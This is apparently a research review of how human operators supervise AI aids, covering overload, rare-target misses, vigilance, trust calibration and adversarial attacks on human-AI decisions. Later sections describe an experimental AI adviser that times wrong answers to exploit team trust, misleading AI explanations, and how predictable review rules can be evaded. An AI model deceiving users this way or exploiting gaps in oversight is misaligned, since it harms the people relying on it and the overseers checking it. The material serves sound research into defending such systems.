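Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% adds fewer than five alerts an hour but doubles the wait, because an operator cannot use quiet minutes to handle alerts that have not yet arrived. If ten extra alerts arrive together, they bring 400 seconds of work. At 50% utilisation, the operator has 30 seconds of each minute to spare and clears the extra work in about 13 minutes. At 95%, the operator has only 3 seconds of each minute to spare, so clearing it takes more than two hours, and another burst will probably arrive before then. If every alert took exactly 40 seconds, average waits would halve but would climb just as steeply.

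People usually adapt to an overloaded queue, and the easiest way is to spend less time on each alert. At 27 seconds per alert, the operator could handle all 120 at 90% utilisation. The queue then affects checking in the same way as a deadline, even though nobody has set one. Network security teams work through queues like this, and an opponent can lengthen them on purpose.

Many alarms at once can also make people fixate on a wrong explanation. Cummings and colleagues describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and nothing on the panel showed it. Hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time, and the operators coped by concentrating on a few wrong hypotheses and ignoring information that did not fit them.

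### Missing what rarely appears

Even with enough time for each case, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that established it. People searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed 20% of targets when half of the images contained one and 46% when 2% did. The images stayed on the screen until the searcher dismissed them.

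People miss more targets when targets are rare because they require more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies of luggage screening, which have found that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to answer "target", by 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on their sensitivity (d′). In effect, people applied a stricter threshold without deciding to. The shift was larger when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn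 to expect none.

The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, or between people with short time limits and people with none. The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported more extreme results, a common sign that weak findings went unpublished. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

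The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where they knew that they were in a study and half of the cases were positive. In that session they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

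False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had only changed their threshold, a rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have brought false alarms down from 27% to about 10%. By the d′ formula, their sensitivity fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, so they may also have searched less well in the clinic. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 cases of each kind. The settings differed in other ways too. In the clinic, a false alarm can send a healthy woman for further tests, and this alone could make radiologists more reluctant to report a cancer there. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

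People miss still rarer targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport security. The detection rate fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency fell. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A missed item in the game harms nobody, but Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport staff also tend to miss rare targets.

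Adding common targets does not stop people from missing rare ones. In one experiment, half of the images contained a target, but people missed 11% of the common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of a kind that appeared in 1% of images. People seem to learn how often each kind appears. An air defence crew that sees many hostile drones may therefore stay ready for drones but miss a rare cruise missile.

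Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that they also raised false alarms. More recent experiments have had some success with motivating searchers and giving them false feedback that exaggerates their misses.

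### Attention over a long watch

In a screening task, the image stays on the screen while the searcher examines it. In a vigilance task, the signal appears and then disappears, so someone who is not paying attention at that moment misses it. An air defence display has features of both, since a contact stays on the screen but keeps moving closer.

Performance in laboratory vigilance tasks usually drops most in the first 20 to 30 minutes. One leading explanation is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Some researchers doubt that the laboratory result applies to real jobs, where people take breaks, talk and have several things to do. In one simulation that Wohleber et al. describe, the decline disappeared when people could destroy the threats they detected.

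To test a more realistic mixture, Wohleber et al. had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The students had to respond to something about twice a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, a target recognition aid marked tanks in a photograph as enemies, and the student had 20 seconds to approve or reject a strike. The aid's recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other. The students had several tasks and short deadlines, but an easy workload and no opponent.

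With the 60% aid, accuracy on the tanks held up for about 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. Between 90 and 105 minutes, it was two standard deviations below its level in the first 15 minutes. It recovered completely in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see on the map that the drones were nearly home. With the 87% aid, the fall was smaller and shorter. Accuracy on the easier task, counting coloured symbols, showed no lasting decline. The recovery suggests that much of the loss was due to lower motivation, because people usually need rest to recover from mental exhaustion and the students had none.

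The students also agreed with the aid less as time passed, contrary to the prediction that tired people rely on machines more. Wohleber et al. suggest that judging the aid's advice had become a chore that tired students stopped doing. Or the students may have just answered more carelessly. With only two possible answers, someone who guesses agrees with any aid half the time, so guessing would lower agreement with the 87% aid without a loss of trust.

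Two hours is still only part of a working shift, and the participants were students. Physiological studies give some further support for a decline. For example, *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* found that brain activity associated with monitoring weakened the longer people supervised an automated system. Military crews can also be tired before the task begins. Those who search sonar data for undersea threats first spend time on the water deploying the autonomous vehicles that collect it, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of searchers who get automatic cues.

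### What an AI filter leaves for the operator

An AI filter that removes harmless alerts should help with most of these problems, because it shortens the queue and makes threats more common among the remaining alerts. In the air defence example, 5 of 1,000 contacts (0.5%) are hostile, compared with about 9% of the flagged ones. In the smartphone game, an increase that large would turn a rarely seen item into one that players nearly always found. The students with the more reliable aid were more accurate and rated their workload at 32 out of 100, compared with 40 for the others. Automation also helped in the 18 studies behind the lumberjack effect while it was working properly.

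The time a filter saves depends on which alerts it removes. Suppose half of the 120 alerts in the queue are obvious and take 20 seconds each, while the other half are puzzling and take 60. A filter that removes all the obvious ones halves the number of alerts but saves only 20 of the 80 minutes. The operator still has 60 minutes of puzzling alerts to handle every hour. Utilisation is therefore 100%, and delays still grow without limit.

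The filter also creates a much rarer target, the hostile contact it fails to flag. Each unflagged contact in the air defence example has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being hostile. A second operator who spent the hour rechecking all 945 unflagged contacts would have under 4 seconds for each and would come across one hostile contact every four hours on average. If that operator detected 27% of them, as the game's players did with the rarest items, the crew would gain one extra detection in about 15 hours of continuous work. Few people could keep that up, and a lapse in attention would be understandable.

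The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation. Automating the routine work leaves people the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and takes away the practice that would keep them good at it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies the point to AI models that can report safety-critical signals but leave them out when working on a narrower task. An operator who trusts such a model has no particular reason to look for what it left out. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) similarly describes the supervisor's job as making very few interventions, each critically important.

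Both views can be right about the same filter, because they concern different duties. An operator who only judges flagged cases gets a shorter list with more real threats in it. One who must also catch what the filter misses has a worse job than without the filter, and organisations often give one person both duties without providing time for the second. That person's inattention may be hard for others to notice. A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver lets go, but a driver can keep holding it without watching the track. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) points out that the handle can miss a loss of vigilance, and found that a belt measuring drivers' breathing gave the clearest signs of fatigue.

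## How people learn how far to trust an AI aid

An operator who cannot check every recommendation has to accept some unchecked, and usually chooses by how well the AI aid has done before. Trust of this kind works like an estimate that changes with experience. The operator sees a recommendation, acts, finds out whether it was right and adjusts the estimate. A simple rule for the adjustment is:

new estimate = old estimate + r × (outcome − old estimate)

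The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r is the learning rate. Suppose an air defence operator starts a shift believing that 90% of the software's flags are real, and r is 0.1. One false alarm lowers the estimate to 81%, and a second lowers it to 73%. Only about 9% of flags are real in the air defence example, so the estimate will average about 19% after 20 flags. Twenty flags take about 22 minutes at 65 seconds each.

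In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to trust machines, Lee and See (2004) report that a first-order differential equation, the continuous form of this rule, can describe how trust falls after a fault and then recovers. The rule covers only part of what they mean by trust, which they treat as an attitude, separate from the act of relying on a machine. Whether people act on their trust also depends on their workload, their self-confidence and the time they have, so an operator may trust an aid but be too busy to switch it on.

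An operator who learns quickly adapts sooner when an aid's accuracy changes, but also reacts more to chance. If an opponent cuts the aid's accuracy from 85% to 60%, an operator with a learning rate of 0.1 makes half of the adjustment within 7 outcomes, while one with a rate of 0.01 needs 69. However, three wrong answers in a row lower the faster learner's estimate from 85% to 62%, even if the aid hasn't changed.

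### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often the AI is right in the case at hand, so an operator needs to know more than its average accuracy. Suppose an aid identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in rain, and it rains half the time. The operator alone is right 75% of the time in either. Always following the aid gives 77.5% accuracy, barely better than working alone. Following it in clear weather and ignoring it in rain gives 85%.

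The operator's trust needs what Lee and See call resolution and specificity here. Trust has resolution when large changes in the machine's ability produce large changes in trust, and specificity when it applies to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole. An operator who learns only that the aid is "right about three-quarters of the time" has trust with neither property.

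Trust also affects what people learn about an aid. Suppose two operators each believe that they are right 80% of the time unaided, and a new system is right 85% of the time. One guesses that the system is right 82% of the time, uses it and sees it do well. The other guesses 78%, works by hand and never finds out that the system is better. Lee and See suggest that small differences in initial trust can in this way lead one person to rely fully on a machine and another to reject it. The problem is worst with machines that act, such as a pump controller, because nobody can watch the controller work while running the pump by hand. An operator who ignores software that marks targets on a display can still see its marks.

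People check a machine less often when they trust it highly, so they can miss its errors. If an aid is 85% accurate and an operator checks a tenth of its answers and assumes the rest are right, the operator will find an average of 1.5 errors per 100 answers and conclude that the aid is 98.5% accurate.

### What false alarms and misses teach

An operator using warning software needs to estimate both how often its flags are correct and how often it is right not to flag something. False alarms lower the first estimate, so people respond to flags more slowly or ignore them. Misses lower the second, so people start searching the unflagged contacts themselves, which leaves less time for other tasks.

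An experiment in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) supports this division. An aid told participants whether to expect an enemy target, and they then searched a series of images for it, as a drone operator might. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and which kind of error it made. They compared four theories, and the only one that explained what people did had several separate trust processes. The participants had one task and no adaptive opponent.

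In practice, people get very different amounts of evidence for the two estimates. The air defence software produces about 200 false alarms for every hostile contact it misses. The operator discovers a false alarm as soon as they check it, but may never discover a miss. This may be one reason false alarms have sometimes done more damage than misses in experiments.

The imbalance can also mislead a crew about where to set the threshold. At the stricter setting described earlier, the crew sees far fewer false alarms, but misses rise from one every four hours to nearly one an hour. A crew that judges the software by its flags will think it has greatly improved.

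### When the outcome is late, hidden or disputed

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but people who deal with crime and war often learn much later or never. The cases they do learn about are also not a fair sample.

Suppose criminals attempt 10 fraudulent payments a week at a bank, and the bank's software flags 8 of them. Investigators confirm all 8. Customers report half of the frauds that the software misses, but only after two months. For each week, the bank eventually knows of 8 caught frauds and 1 missed one, so it estimates the software's hit rate at 89% when it is really 80%.

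Then the criminals change their method, and the software catches only 4 in 10 frauds. For the first two months, the investigators see 4 caught frauds a week and 1 late report of a fraud from before the change, so the hit rate appears to be 80%. When reports of frauds from after the change come in, it appears to be 57%, still above the true 40%. The only early sign is that confirmed frauds have halved, which could just as well mean that fewer criminals are trying.

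Military outcomes can be even harder to establish. If an unflagged aircraft crosses the sector and goes home, the crew may never learn whether it was on a reconnaissance flight. If a flagged aircraft turns away after a radio warning, it could have been an attacker that gave up or an airliner that obeyed. After a strike, the two sides may disagree about who was in the building, and the people who approved the strike have a reason to believe their own side's account. Under the simple rule above, an operator who counts every quiet night as a success for the software will trust it more and more, and an opponent can build up that trust by deliberately staying quiet.

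### Correcting the wrong decision

People can learn the wrong lesson from even an obvious failure if several recommendations led up to it. In Parakh and Feigh's *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people commanded a naval force in a computer game with two AI advisers. DefenseAI recommended how many of the player's five aircraft to send to protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player had 30 seconds to enter a decision while the game kept running. The enemy followed rules the researchers had written and did not adapt to the player.

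Players could see a running score, but each decision's effects emerged over several minutes and mixed with those of other decisions. A full game had 14 recommendations and one final result.

Thirty people who played video games took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them over six games each. Neither adviser was consistently right. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas DefenseAI tended to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI favoured attacking early, but the timing of the attack mattered less to the score. Players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a loss, but were more likely to keep their timing after a win (p = 0.002 for the difference).

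Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, but they inferred blame from the players' moves. They asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers. The main analysis of attack timing includes only pairs of games in which the player kept the same defensive strategy, so it could not have shown anyone correcting their defence. A second analysis allowed some changes in defence and found the same shift in attack timing. A player who attacked later after losing may have become more cautious without blaming OffenseAI. The experiment better supports a more modest claim, that losing did not reliably lead people to reconsider the decision that had hurt them most.

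### Does knowing about AI help?

People have some trust in an AI aid before they first use it. This trust can come from their organisation, as it did for Patriot missile crews whose units favoured the automatic settings, or from what they know about AI in general.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied general knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten military aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They had no other tasks and faced no adaptive opponent.

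Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. People with the lowest scores switched their answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to a peak of 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the index. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

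The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than the title suggests, because it counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The AI's advice was right only about half the time, and people averaged 53% in practice rounds on a choice between two answers, so someone near that average would lose almost no accuracy by following the advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

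In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for other differences between them.

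The cadets overrelied less, but it is hard to say why. They were better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice against 52% for the public, although practice accuracy did not predict overreliance in the statistical model. They also took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. And they were more sceptical of AI. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets they were outnumbered by 7 points. AI background did not significantly predict overreliance either, but the model included only a straight-line effect, so this result doesn't refute the earlier curve.

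The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at similar rates, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate underreliance. If 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with advice, close to the paper's total of 516. That total therefore seems to include trials in which the person was already right and had no answer to change. If so, the similar percentages reveal little about whether cadets were more willing than the public to accept a useful correction.

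### Stating how reliable the aid is

When operators can't learn enough from outcomes, they can be told how accurate the aid is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with a simulated aid for infantry. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers it. If no answer comes, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the 24 participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed.

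There is little field evidence. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 soldiers fired live rounds with an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. The difference in reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, but 12 people are too few to rule out an important effect.

A general description of an AI's reliability influences people much less than a figure does. Horowitz and Kahn told some people that the AI had been extensively tested and others that it was still undergoing testing. The better description raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, and it made little difference to people who already distrusted AI. The West Point cadets responded more strongly, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign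 of good calibration. The response was reasonable given what the cadets were told, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

A correct accuracy figure can also mislead if it describes other conditions. Telling the operator in the rain example that the aid is 77.5% accurate would encourage them to follow it in all weather. They need separate figures for clear weather and rain, and someone has to measure both again when the opponent changes tactics.

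### Showing confidence

An AI aid can give a separate confidence score for each case. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 28 people, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator while directing four drones against air defences. The drones' combined sensors gave each of five possible targets a score from 0 to 100%, and participants were supposed to treat any target that scored above 80% as real and attack it. Some scores were wrong and pointed to decoys. In half of the missions, participants also had to avoid hostile boats. The decoys did not adapt to what participants did. The defence company CAE funded the study and employs both researchers.

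When scores were mostly wrong, participants identified fewer targets correctly, even though they could open the separate sensor readings to check. They did notice the problem, as their trust averaged 2.4 out of 5 in those missions and 3.8 in missions with mostly accurate scores. Their feedback was unusually good, because they received a report after each decision on whether the target had been real.

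Scielzo and Lin also argue that the first few scores in a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy hardly moved it. Their averages cannot establish this. For example, a person who follows the simple updating rule without anchoring might start at 50% trust with a learning rate of 0.3. This person's trust would end at 59% after three wrong scores and then two right ones, but at 41% after three right scores and then two wrong ones. Average trust over the mission would be 36% in the first case and 64% in the second, so comparing averages would wrongly suggest that first impressions had lasted. The paper's design table and results section also give different orders of good and bad scores for two of the four missions.

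Even accurate confidence scores may do little once people have seen the AI's answer, as Rastogi and colleagues found in their student-prediction experiment.

### Practising with failures

In training, the instructor knows which contacts were hostile and can tell trainees the outcomes that crews don't learn in real operations. Trainees can also follow the aid into a mistake to see what happens, which would be too dangerous for a crew on watch. Lee and See report that a lasting fault lowers trust until operators understand it and learn to work around it, so practice should show people that the aid can fail and when it does. They also cite research in which people who expected a machine to be perfect stopped using it after finding that it wasn't. Seeing the aid fail early in training should make that reaction less likely.

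Trainees may not see enough of an aid's errors in a short course to judge its accuracy. In 20 cases, an aid that is 95% accurate makes one error on average, and one that is 85% accurate makes three. But about 18% of trainees would see the less accurate aid make at most one error in 20 cases, and they could mistake it for the better one. With 100 cases, the two are easy to tell apart.

Losing alone is also not enough to teach people how far to trust an aid. Players in the naval game had two practice games and six more to learn from their losses, and many still changed the less important decision. An instructor who replays the game and shows what each recommendation led to would give them much better evidence, although nobody has tested this in that game.

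Instructors can stage only the failures they know about, and they have to make those failures more common in training than in real use. If an aid fails once in 50 cases, trainees might need to see it fail once in five to get enough practice at catching the error. They could then leave the course trusting the aid too little, so the instructor should also tell them the real failure rate.

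## What an opponent can do to a shared decision

An opponent looks for failures that a crew's training did not cover. At an air defence console, a decoy or a disguise can make the software mislabel a contact, and a crowd of contacts can use up the operator's attention. False alarms can destroy the operator's trust in the software, and a run of correct answers can build up that trust before a wrong one. If the crew examines only some contacts, an opponent who knows which ones can hide the attack among the rest.

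Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI model give a wrong answer. They found nine, about 0.1%, that dealt meaningfully with human factors such as trust. They may have missed some, because they narrowed the list using keywords and a software comparison of abstracts before checking papers by hand. The list would also leave out most psychological and military research on deception. Even so, the count suggests that people who study attacks on AI rarely consider the person using it.

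### Deceiving the software

An opponent who wants to fool the software needs to know which features it relies on. The opponent can then build a harmless decoy with the features of a threat, disguise a real threat as something harmless, or alter details of the input that a person might not notice. The operator then sees a wrong label or no label.

The operator can correct the label only with evidence that the opponent has not also corrupted. Fan and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. The driver may not have looked at the sign, but feels the car speed up and can brake. In a case like this, having a person involved makes it harder for the opponent to succeed.

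Suppose a disguise gets past the software 40% of the time, and an operator who looks independently catches 80% of those cases. Then 8% of attacks succeed. If the disguise also confuses the operator, who then catches only 20% of those cases, the success rate rises to 32%. Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which altered images misled both software and people who had little time to look, so a hurried operator may be a poor second check.

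Airline crews now routinely face corrupted data. False satellite signals can make an aircraft's computers calculate the wrong position. Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that ground-proximity systems have issued pull-up alerts when aircraft were at a safe height. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025), a notice from the international pilots' federation, warns that a wrong position can also suppress an alert the crew needs. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, industry data show more than 430,000 cases of blocked or false satellite signals in 2024.

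Pilots can compare other sources of navigation, but this takes effort. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a briefing for the European Union's aviation safety agency, Franklin (2026) points out that workload rises quickly as crews cross-check, and that they may not know at first whether only their own aircraft has a problem. Corrupted data can therefore take up the crew's attention even when it doesn't deceive them.

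### Using up the operator's attention

Saturation means sending more real or false threats than the defender can examine. An opponent can do this without knowing how the software works, as long as they know roughly how many cases the crew can handle and what makes a case appear on the crew's screen.

Suppose a crew can examine ten contacts before an attack arrives. They will examine a missile that comes alone, but if it comes with 39 decoys that look the same on the display, they have only a one in four chance of examining it. The software still flags the missile, but it flags every decoy too. Requiring a person to examine each case makes this attack easier, because long queues form well before people are fully occupied.

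The closest experimental evidence comes from false alerts in cockpits. In *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew simulated flights while an attacker interfered with their safety systems. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, but not what would happen or when. In one flight, up to ten false aircraft set off the collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Pilots are expected to obey it within seconds.

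Most pilots obeyed at first. After an average of 4.5 false instructions, 26 of the 30 lowered the alert level so that the system stopped giving instructions. Eleven of them eventually switched the system to standby, which also stopped its warnings. They said responding took too much work and the alerts distracted them. Three others suspected the alerts were false but kept obeying because lowering the level seemed riskier.

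In another flight, a false terrain warning sounded as the pilots came in to land. Twenty abandoned the first landing and generally described the choice as automatic. By the second approach, most were sure of their position and wanted to silence the alarm. Twelve switched the system off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight. Across the two systems, pilots switched off the one under attack in 38% of cases.

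Switching off a system that keeps giving false alarms is reasonable, but it would have left these pilots without a warning if a real aircraft or hillside had appeared. An opponent who can get the operator to turn the software off doesn't need to make it miss a threat. Smith and colleagues tested each pilot with an experimenter as a limited co-pilot, and pilots who expected an attack may have become suspicious sooner than an ordinary crew would. However, experience outside the simulator raises similar concerns. A workgroup on false satellite signals called the number of false ground-proximity alerts "astounding" and warned of an "increasing normalization of risk", in findings included in a document from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

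### Timing attacks to the operator's trust

The false alerts worked by destroying the operator's trust in the software. An opponent who wants the operator to follow a wrong answer has to preserve that trust, and needs to know how quickly it falls after an error and how quickly it recovers. Software that acts alone will repeat an error as often as the opponent can cause it, but an operator who sees the errors may stop following the software's advice.

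Fan and colleagues simulated attacks on a shared decision, with no human participants. The simulated person is right 90% of the time when working alone and does ten tasks with an AI that is right 80% of the time. The person follows the AI when their trust in it is above a threshold and otherwise uses their own judgement. An attack makes the AI's answer wrong but cannot mislead the person directly.

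An opponent did the most damage with two attacks, provided that the AI gave correct answers between them for long enough that the user's trust could recover. With more attacks, the damage levelled off or fell, because repeated errors reduced the user's trust in the AI.

Their formulas can show how much the timing matters, and how much depends on who is more accurate. Suppose that an attacked answer is always wrong, and that the person starts trusting the AI again three tasks after a single error but never after two in a row. The average numbers of errors in ten tasks are then:

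| Timing of the attacks | Person 90% accurate, AI 80% | Person 80% accurate, AI 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| First two tasks | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Last two tasks | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| First and last tasks | 3.3 | 3.1 |

In the first column, where the person is more accurate than the AI, two early attacks leave the person slightly better off than no attack because they push the person back to their own judgement. The same attacks nearly triple the errors in the second column, where the AI is more accurate. An opponent can therefore do great harm by destroying trust in an AI that is better than its user. For many screening jobs, this is a more realistic worry than the simulation's main setting.

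Fan and colleagues varied the accuracies and the trust threshold and found that the best number of attacks changed only slightly with the accuracies. They did not check the trust rule itself against people's behaviour. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of how the person's trust worked, which a real opponent would rarely have. The simulation is a good reason to test spaced attacks on people, but it does not show that two attacks would work best against them.

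### A hostile adviser in a team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put an AI adviser into 25 teams of three university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and then divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. Everyone learned the correct answer at the end of the round.

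The AI was honest and 75% accurate for ten rounds. For the next 15, it tried to lower the team's score, choosing when to give a wrong answer by predicting how the students' trust would change. One version of the attacker made these predictions with a formula from psychology, and the other used a neural network fitted to players' behaviour.

The 13 teams that faced the neural network scored significantly lower than in the honest rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the other version also scored lower, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The main text shows the size of the losses only in charts.

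The students became suspicious and gave fewer points to the neural-network attacker's answers as the game went on. An error on an easy question may have greatly reduced their trust in it. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The teams also failed to learn who their best player was, so the points they took away from the AI did not reliably go to the person most likely to be right.

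Some of the loss must come from having a less accurate adviser, regardless of when it was wrong. How much is unclear, because no team played with an AI that was wrong just as often but at random. The neural network did significantly more damage than the other version (p < 0.05), which suggests that timing matters, unless it also gave wrong advice more often. The experiment had an adaptive opponent but no second task. Its players learned the right answer within minutes, and operators who wait weeks for an outcome would probably take longer to become suspicious.

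Musaffar and colleagues replayed the games to four now-superseded language models and asked them to divide the points. The models' scores also fell significantly in the attack rounds. One model did notably better when it could read the students' conversation as well as their past results. Teams may be able to protect themselves by discussing the reasons for an answer, since the discussion contains clues that a record of right and wrong answers does not.

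### Explanations for wrong answers

An attacker can also use an AI's explanations to mislead people. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions each, with an answer and an explanation from an AI. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, using the same styles to support wrong answers as right ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. They had no competing task, and the attacker did not adapt to them.

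About 65% of ratings rested on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Average trust in some of the main groups was:

| Ratings | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |

People who judged by the explanation trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, and the difference of 0.06 could be due to chance. Those who used their own knowledge told right answers from wrong ones much better, because they gave more trust to the right ones. They still trusted wrong answers almost as much as the others did (4.47 against 4.53). Prior knowledge therefore seems to have helped people recognize good advice more than it helped them spot bad advice.

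This comparison has a weakness, because participants chose which reasons to give. Someone who recognises a correct answer will naturally say that they relied on knowledge, and this will happen more often on easy questions. To test whether knowledge protects people, researchers would have to teach half the participants the subject first.

People with a bachelor's degree trusted wrong answers 0.56 points less than right ones, while people with less formal education trusted them only 0.19 points less. The gap was smallest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 0.14. In health and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. The most persuasive explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with statistics, citations or equations, features people normally look for in expert advice.

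Fan and colleagues describe trust in right and wrong answers as nearly identical, but that applies only to ratings based on the explanation. Across all ratings, people rated their trust in right answers about 0.4 points higher. The study also had no group that saw the wrong answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. It relied on people's ratings of their own trust, and a person who rates an answer 4.5 out of 7 might still reject it when something depends on the choice.

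The ratings cast doubt on the timing simulation's assumption that people will notice an attacked answer and lose trust. Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If fluent explanations keep people from noticing most errors, an opponent may be able to attack more often than the simulation suggests.

### Predictable review and random review

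A second person can rarely check all of an operator's decisions or an AI's answers, so organisations need a rule for choosing which cases to review. If they review only cases where the AI has low confidence, an opponent who knows this will try to produce cases where the AI is confident but wrong, and reviewers will never see those cases, however skilled they are.

Game theorists study the problem as an inspection game. Suppose an opponent gains G when a hostile case gets through and loses L when a reviewer catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, the opponent's average result is (1 − p)G − pL. When p is greater than G ÷ (G + L), this result is negative and the opponent is better off not attacking.

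If an opponent gains 1 from an attack that succeeds and loses 9 from one that is caught, attacking loses on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. Reviewers who catch 80% of the hostile cases they examine can exceed that threshold by reviewing more than 12.5% of all cases at random, since 80% of 12.5% is 10%. If they review the same number of cases by a fixed rule that the opponent knows and can avoid, the chance of being caught is zero.

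The necessary amount of review rises steeply as the opponent's loss shrinks:

| Loss if caught, for a gain of 1 | Chance of being caught must exceed | Share of cases to review at random |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | over 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% | over 31% |
| 1 | 50% | over 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | over 83% |
| 0.1 | 91% | impossible |

The last row describes an opponent who cannot really be punished, such as one who sends cheap drones or works from a country that will not prosecute. With these reviewers, an opponent who stands to lose less than a quarter of what they could gain will keep attacking even if the defender reviews everything. Random review of 12.5% of cases would catch only one attack in ten. The defender therefore has to stop attacks rather than deter them, and random review is mainly useful for finding what the usual rule misses.

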